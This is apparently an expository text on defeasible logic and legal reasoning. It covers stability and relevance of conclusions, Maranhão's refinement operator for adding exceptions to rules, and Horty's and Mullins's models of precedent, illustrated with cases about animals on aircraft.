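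Deciding relevance is harder than deciding stability. It requires finding a set of facts under which the conclusion is not yet stable but becomes stable once the answer is added, and testing each candidate set is itself a stability problem. Odekerken and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder than both NP and co-NP. In their tests without priorities, checking one possible answer under the police rules took 0.2 seconds on average and 4.8 seconds at most. For artificial theories with 150 literals, the program finished only 13 of 75 cases within the limit of ten minutes per case.

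### Stability as resistance to contraction

Di Florio and colleagues intended their definitions of expansion, contraction and revision as a way to re-examine stability, but they did not carry the idea out. The definitions still imply that, if the only permitted changes are additions of facts, a conclusion is stable exactly when no permitted change is a contraction by that conclusion. In theories without loops, the logic can refute whatever it cannot prove, so finding such a contraction is Pasetto's problem restricted to additions. Stability is a stricter requirement for explanations, because the same arguments must survive along with the conclusion.

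Stable conclusions, like those of classical logic, survive any new admissible facts, because every later set of facts was already among those considered. But someone who accepted only stable conclusions could not conclude that a licence holder may lend until somebody had proved solvency. Writing every exception into the rule has the same drawback, which defeasible rules were meant to avoid.

The suggestion is harder to carry out when rules and priorities can change as well as facts. The conclusions that no ranking can remove survive any change in priorities, but hardly any conclusion survives every deletion of rules. A useful definition would therefore have to specify which rules and priorities can change.

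## Revising a rule when a case brings unforeseen facts

The tests for stability consider only facts that appear in the conditions of some rule, but a case can also have a feature that no rule mentions. Adding such a fact to a defeasible theory doesn't change the verdict, however unjust it seems. Suppose the drafters of a code didn't think of self-defence, so its only rule is that killers ought to be punished. If John kills a man who attacked him, then under this rule John ought to be punished. An interpreter who thinks that is wrong has to change the rule.

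Alchourrón and Bulygin used the term *axiological gap* for cases where the law has an answer, but that answer doesn't take into account a circumstance that the interpreter thinks should matter.

### Adding an exception instead of deleting the rule

Maranhão (2006), in *Why Was Alchourrón Afraid of Snakes?*, proposes an operator called *refinement* for such cases. (The snake is the symbol |∼, which logicians use for defeasible inference.) It takes a theory K, a sentence *a* from K that needs restricting, and a *conditioning function* h, which picks the exceptional circumstance h(*a*):

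**Internal refinement:** K # a = K ÷ (h(a) → a)

So the interpreter contracts by the rule's application to the exceptional case, and not by the rule as a whole. For John, this works as follows, with the arrow read as in classical logic:

1. The sentence *a* is *kill → punish*, and h(*a*) is *selfDefence*.
2. The interpreter contracts by (*kill ∧ selfDefence*) → *punish*.
3. The original rule implies that sentence, so the contraction removes the original rule too.
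4. The narrower rule (*kill ∧ ¬selfDefence*) → *punish* remains.

Ordinary contraction by *kill → punish* may leave no rule about killing at all. Refinement satisfies the basic AGM postulates for contraction and also *preservation*, which requires K # a to contain ¬h(*a*) → *a*. The old rule therefore still holds wherever the exceptional circumstance is absent.

In classical logic, preservation follows from recovery. Since K contains *a*, adding h(*a*) → *a* back after the contraction must restore *a*. The contracted theory must therefore contain (h(*a*) → *a*) → *a*, which is equivalent to ¬h(*a*) → *a*. A lawyer would want to keep this conditional, unlike the unwanted one that recovery kept in the Cleopatra example.

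The postulates protect the rule outside the exception, but they do not ensure that all those inside it benefit. Whether they do depends on the selection function, as with the small firms in Rome.

Internal refinement leaves the law without a verdict on self-defence. *Global refinement* also adds the opposite verdict for the exceptional case, (*kill ∧ selfDefence*) → *¬punish*. It parallels the Levi identity, since the interpreter first restricts the old sentence and then adds the new one. It satisfies the AGM revision postulates except success, because the new sentence holds only in the exceptional circumstance. For example, someone who believes that water boils at 100°C and then sees it boil at a lower temperature in La Paz restricts the old belief to sea level rather than concluding that water never boils at 100°C.

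The general definition needs a small adjustment for norms. It adds the negation of the old sentence under the condition h(*a*), but the negation of "killers ought to be punished" is not "killers ought not to be punished". In the example above, Maranhão adds the opposite norm directly.

Refinement writes the exception into the rule, which raises the familiar objection that the prosecution would have to disprove self-defence in every trial. Maranhão replies that revising a general rule and applying it to a case are different tasks. A judge who applies the refined rule may presume that there was no self-defence if the defendant's lawyer does not raise it. That answers the objection, but the presumption is itself defeasible, so a court still needs something like defeasible logic to apply the refined code.

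### Two accounts of precedent

Common-law courts routinely change rules in this way. *Modeling Legal Rules* (Holton 2012) describes how a court may concede that a case falls under a rule as currently understood, but hold that further factors, which the rule does not mention, set the case apart. Lawyers call this *distinguishing*. Distinguishing raises a puzzle, because a rule that courts may change whenever they dislike its result does not seem to bind them.

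The philosopher John Horty has formalised two solutions. Both describe a case by its *factors*, which are facts that favour one side or the other. A precedent consists of the case's factors, its outcome, and the court's reason, which is a set of factors favouring the winner.

**Narrowing rules.** On this account, a precedent creates a rule under which the same side wins whenever the same reason is present. A later court may change the rule, subject to two conditions that go back to Joseph Raz and A. W. B. Simpson:

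- The court may only add restrictions to the rule.
- The changed rule must still support the outcome of the case that introduced it, and of every later case that relied on it.

On the other account, a precedent shows which reasons outweigh which. Suppose a court decided for side s because of reason R. Then any reason V for s that includes all of R outweighs any reason U made up of factors in the case that favored the losing side, written U < V. If the existing precedents are consistent, a later court may reach any decision that keeps the ranking consistent, meaning that it never contains both U < V and V < U.

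Horty proves in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that the two accounts permit the same decisions. In outline, suppose an earlier rule applies to a new case, but the court wants to decide the other way because of a reason R′. It must then narrow the rule from "R" to "R, unless R′". The second condition forbids this if all of R′ was present in the earlier case, since the narrowed rule would no longer support the earlier outcome. In exactly that situation, the new decision would rank R′ above R, contradicting the earlier decision's ranking of R above R′, so the other account forbids it too.

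### Two precedents and a new case

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, uses the example of passengers who sue an airline for discrimination because it refused to let their animals on board. The table lists two precedents from that example and a new case in which the person in the next seat has a severe allergy.

| Case | For the passenger | For the airline | Winner and reason |
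|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile | restrained | risk | Airline, because of *risk* |
| Dog | restrained, assistance | risk | Passenger, because of *assistance* |
| New case | restrained, assistance | risk, allergy | Undecided |

Here *restrained* means the animal was in a cage or on a leash, *risk* means it posed a safety or hygiene risk, and *assistance* means it was an assistance animal.

After the first case, the rule is that the airline wins if there is a risk. In the second case, the court adds an exception for assistance animals, which is allowed because the crocodile in the first case was not one. The court also adds a rule that the passenger wins if the animal is an assistance animal. It could not have based the exception on the leash, because a rule that exempts restrained animals would no longer support the decision about the crocodile.

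In terms of priorities, the first case gives *restrained* < *risk* and the second gives *risk* < *assistance*.

In the new case, the rule about assistance animals favours the passenger. The court cannot cite the risk as a reason to decide for the airline, because the exception "unless risk" would undo the decision about the dog, and the ranking already places *risk* below *assistance*. It can cite the allergy, which neither precedent involved. The rule then becomes "assistance, unless allergy", and the ranking places *allergy* above *restrained* and *assistance* together.

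But the court may also follow the precedent and decide that the need for an assistance animal outweighs the allergy. Both accounts specify which decisions the court may make, but not which one it should make.

Horty prefers to think of courts as building a shared ranking of reasons, case by case, instead of creating and modifying rules. A court that distinguishes a precedent can add to this ranking but cannot delete or reverse what is already there, unlike someone who revises the priorities of a defeasible theory.

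### Narrowing the earlier ruling itself

Suppose the next assistance dog is not on a leash, and the only factor for the airline is the risk. Under the ranking, the court must decide for the passenger. A court that wants to avoid this might reinterpret the earlier case, holding that the passenger won because the dog was both an assistance animal and restrained. Mullins calls this *restrictive reinterpretation* and gives the example of common employment, a doctrine under which English employers were not liable for injuries that one employee caused to another. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading earlier cases as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity.

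Such a reinterpretation meets both conditions for narrowing a rule, at least as stated above. "Assistance and restrained" is narrower than "assistance", and it still supports the outcome for the first dog. The two accounts are therefore equivalent only under a stricter reading, in which a court may narrow a rule only by adding an exception for a reason that favours the other side in the new case.

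The lack of a leash is plausibly such a reason, but the absence of a reason for one side is not always a reason for the other. In a trade secrets dispute, for instance, bribing the plaintiff's employee counts against the defendant, but not having bribed anyone does not count in the defendant's favour.

Mullins argues that restrictive reinterpretation is a limited form of overruling. It removes priorities, unlike distinguishing a case, which adds them. After the reinterpretation, *risk* still ranks below *restrained* and *assistance* together, but no longer below *assistance* alone.

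If courts could extend the reason in a precedent without limit, they could include every factor that favoured the winner. Mullins shows that a precedent would then bind only when the new case has all the factors that favoured the winning side and no additional ones against it. The reasons that courts give would no longer constrain anyone. Mullins answers that the constraint is partly informal, because a reading of a precedent becomes harder to avoid once courts have adopted it in related cases. This may explain why courts hold back, but it does not define how far they may extend a reason.

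### Which exception to add

The rule could spare John from punishment with an exception for people whom the victim attacked, for people who acted in self-defence, or for people who acted in self-defence and could not flee. Refinement assumes that the function h supplies the exception, while Horty's accounts let the court choose the reason.

One restriction is that the exception must be general. A court has to cite a circumstance that would excuse anybody, not the fact that the killer was John. The principle of minimal change favours the narrowest such exception, since it leaves the most of the old rule in place. But the narrowest possible exception would list every feature of John's case and help no later defendant. Minimal change is therefore a poor guide here unless the interpreter also considers the rule's purpose.

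Maranhão and Sartor propose that the interpreter compare the possible versions of the rule by how far each promotes or harms the values at stake. An exception for anyone whom the victim had attacked would also cover someone who tracks down and kills the attacker a week later. That would lead to more deaths without helping people to protect themselves, so an exception limited to self-defence is better. Neither the preservation postulate nor the two conditions on narrowing would rule out the broader exception.

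But interpreters who weigh the values differently will still choose different exceptions. An alternative, which Maranhão attributes to Jorge Rodríguez, is to reconstruct what the legislature would have enacted if it had considered the case. The two standards can give different results for an old statute whose drafters held different values from those of a modern court. Asking about the legislature's intentions gives less weight to the judge's own values, but there may be little evidence of what legislators would have thought about a case they never imagined.

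Values may also be needed to decide when to stop adding exceptions. Preservation protects the verdicts outside each exception but not the rule's purpose, so a long series of exceptions, each acceptable on its own, could leave a rule that hardly ever applies. At some point it would be more honest to repeal the rule than to add another exception.

### Whether the new feature matters at all

Alchourrón and Bulygin treat the claim that self-defence ought to matter as an evaluation of the law, not a description of it. Ronald Dworkin held that such moral standards are already part of the law because judges treat them as binding. Refinement does not settle this dispute, but it shows that the interpreter must use judgement to choose h(*a*).

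In Horty's model, judgement is needed earlier, when somebody lists the factors in a case and decides which side each one favours. Suppose a passenger brings a caged assistance crocodile. The factors are the same as in the case of the dog, so the precedent requires the airline to let the crocodile on board. The court can avoid this only by describing the cases in more detail. It might introduce a new factor for dangerous predators, or treat the risk as a matter of degree. *The logic of precedent* (Horty 2025) extends the model to features that vary in degree.

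Unforeseen features create a further problem, because earlier courts had no reason to record them. If nobody asked whether an allergic passenger was sitting near the first dog, a later court cannot tell whether the allergy distinguishes the two cases. The model treats whatever the record omits as absent, which logicians call the *closed-world assumption*. Mullins, discussing factors that consist in the absence of something, notes good arguments for assessing this assumption separately for each factor. The assumption seems especially weak for features nobody had thought of.

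### Whether the order of cases matters

Once courts have decided a set of cases, the order of the cases does not affect the ranking, because the ranking combines the priorities from each case. But the order can affect how courts decide the cases.

Suppose there are no precedents yet, and two courts each have a case about an assistance animal that poses a risk. In the second court's case, a nearby passenger also has an allergy. The first court thinks the need for assistance outweighs the risk, and the second thinks the opposite.

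- If the first court decides first, its passenger wins and the ranking is *risk* < *assistance*. The second court can still decide for the airline, but it has to rely on the allergy.
- If the second court decides first and relies on the risk alone, the ranking is *assistance* < *risk*. The first court must then decide for the airline, even though its case involves no allergy.

The first court's passenger therefore wins or loses depending on which case comes first. The second court could have prevented this by including the allergy in its reason, which would have left the first court free. Stevens (2020) argues in *Setting precedents without making norms?* that judges can sometimes do more to develop general norms by not yet formulating one precisely. The example supports this advice, although people who have to plan their conduct in the meantime get less guidance.

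Refinement depends less on order. An interpreter who adds exceptions for self-defence and for minors to the rule about killing gets the same refined rule in either order, as long as they pick the same exceptions both times.

In real legal systems, the court's rank matters as well as the date. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) treats an earlier relevant case as potentially binding only if it comes from a court with authority over the present one. The precedent can lose its force if a court with the necessary power overrules it, or if the court that decided it ignored a binding precedent without the authority to do so. In the example, a higher court could therefore undo the effect of the unlucky order.

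Courts also make mistakes, so actual precedents may contradict one another. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto studies a generalisation of the ranking account, suggested by Horty, that does not assume consistent precedents. Under this generalisation, a new decision must not introduce new inconsistencies.

### Acquiring norms one case at a time

In 2022, Canavotto and Horty proposed that machines could acquire norms in the same piecemeal way. People would judge particular cases instead of writing a complete code in advance, and their decisions would build up a ranking of reasons. If a situation has an unforeseen feature, someone can judge it and add the result, provided it is consistent with earlier judgements.

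This avoids having to anticipate every exception, but somebody still has to identify the relevant factors. The order of cases also matters, because an early judgement based on too broad a reason would bind the machine in situations that whoever made the judgement never considered.

According to its funder, WWTF, a project led by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) draws on Horty's theory of reasons for agents that learn by trial and error. In that theory, priorities among reasons can depend on further reasons, so an assistance animal's usefulness could outweigh the risk it poses when the animal is a dog, but not when it is a crocodile.
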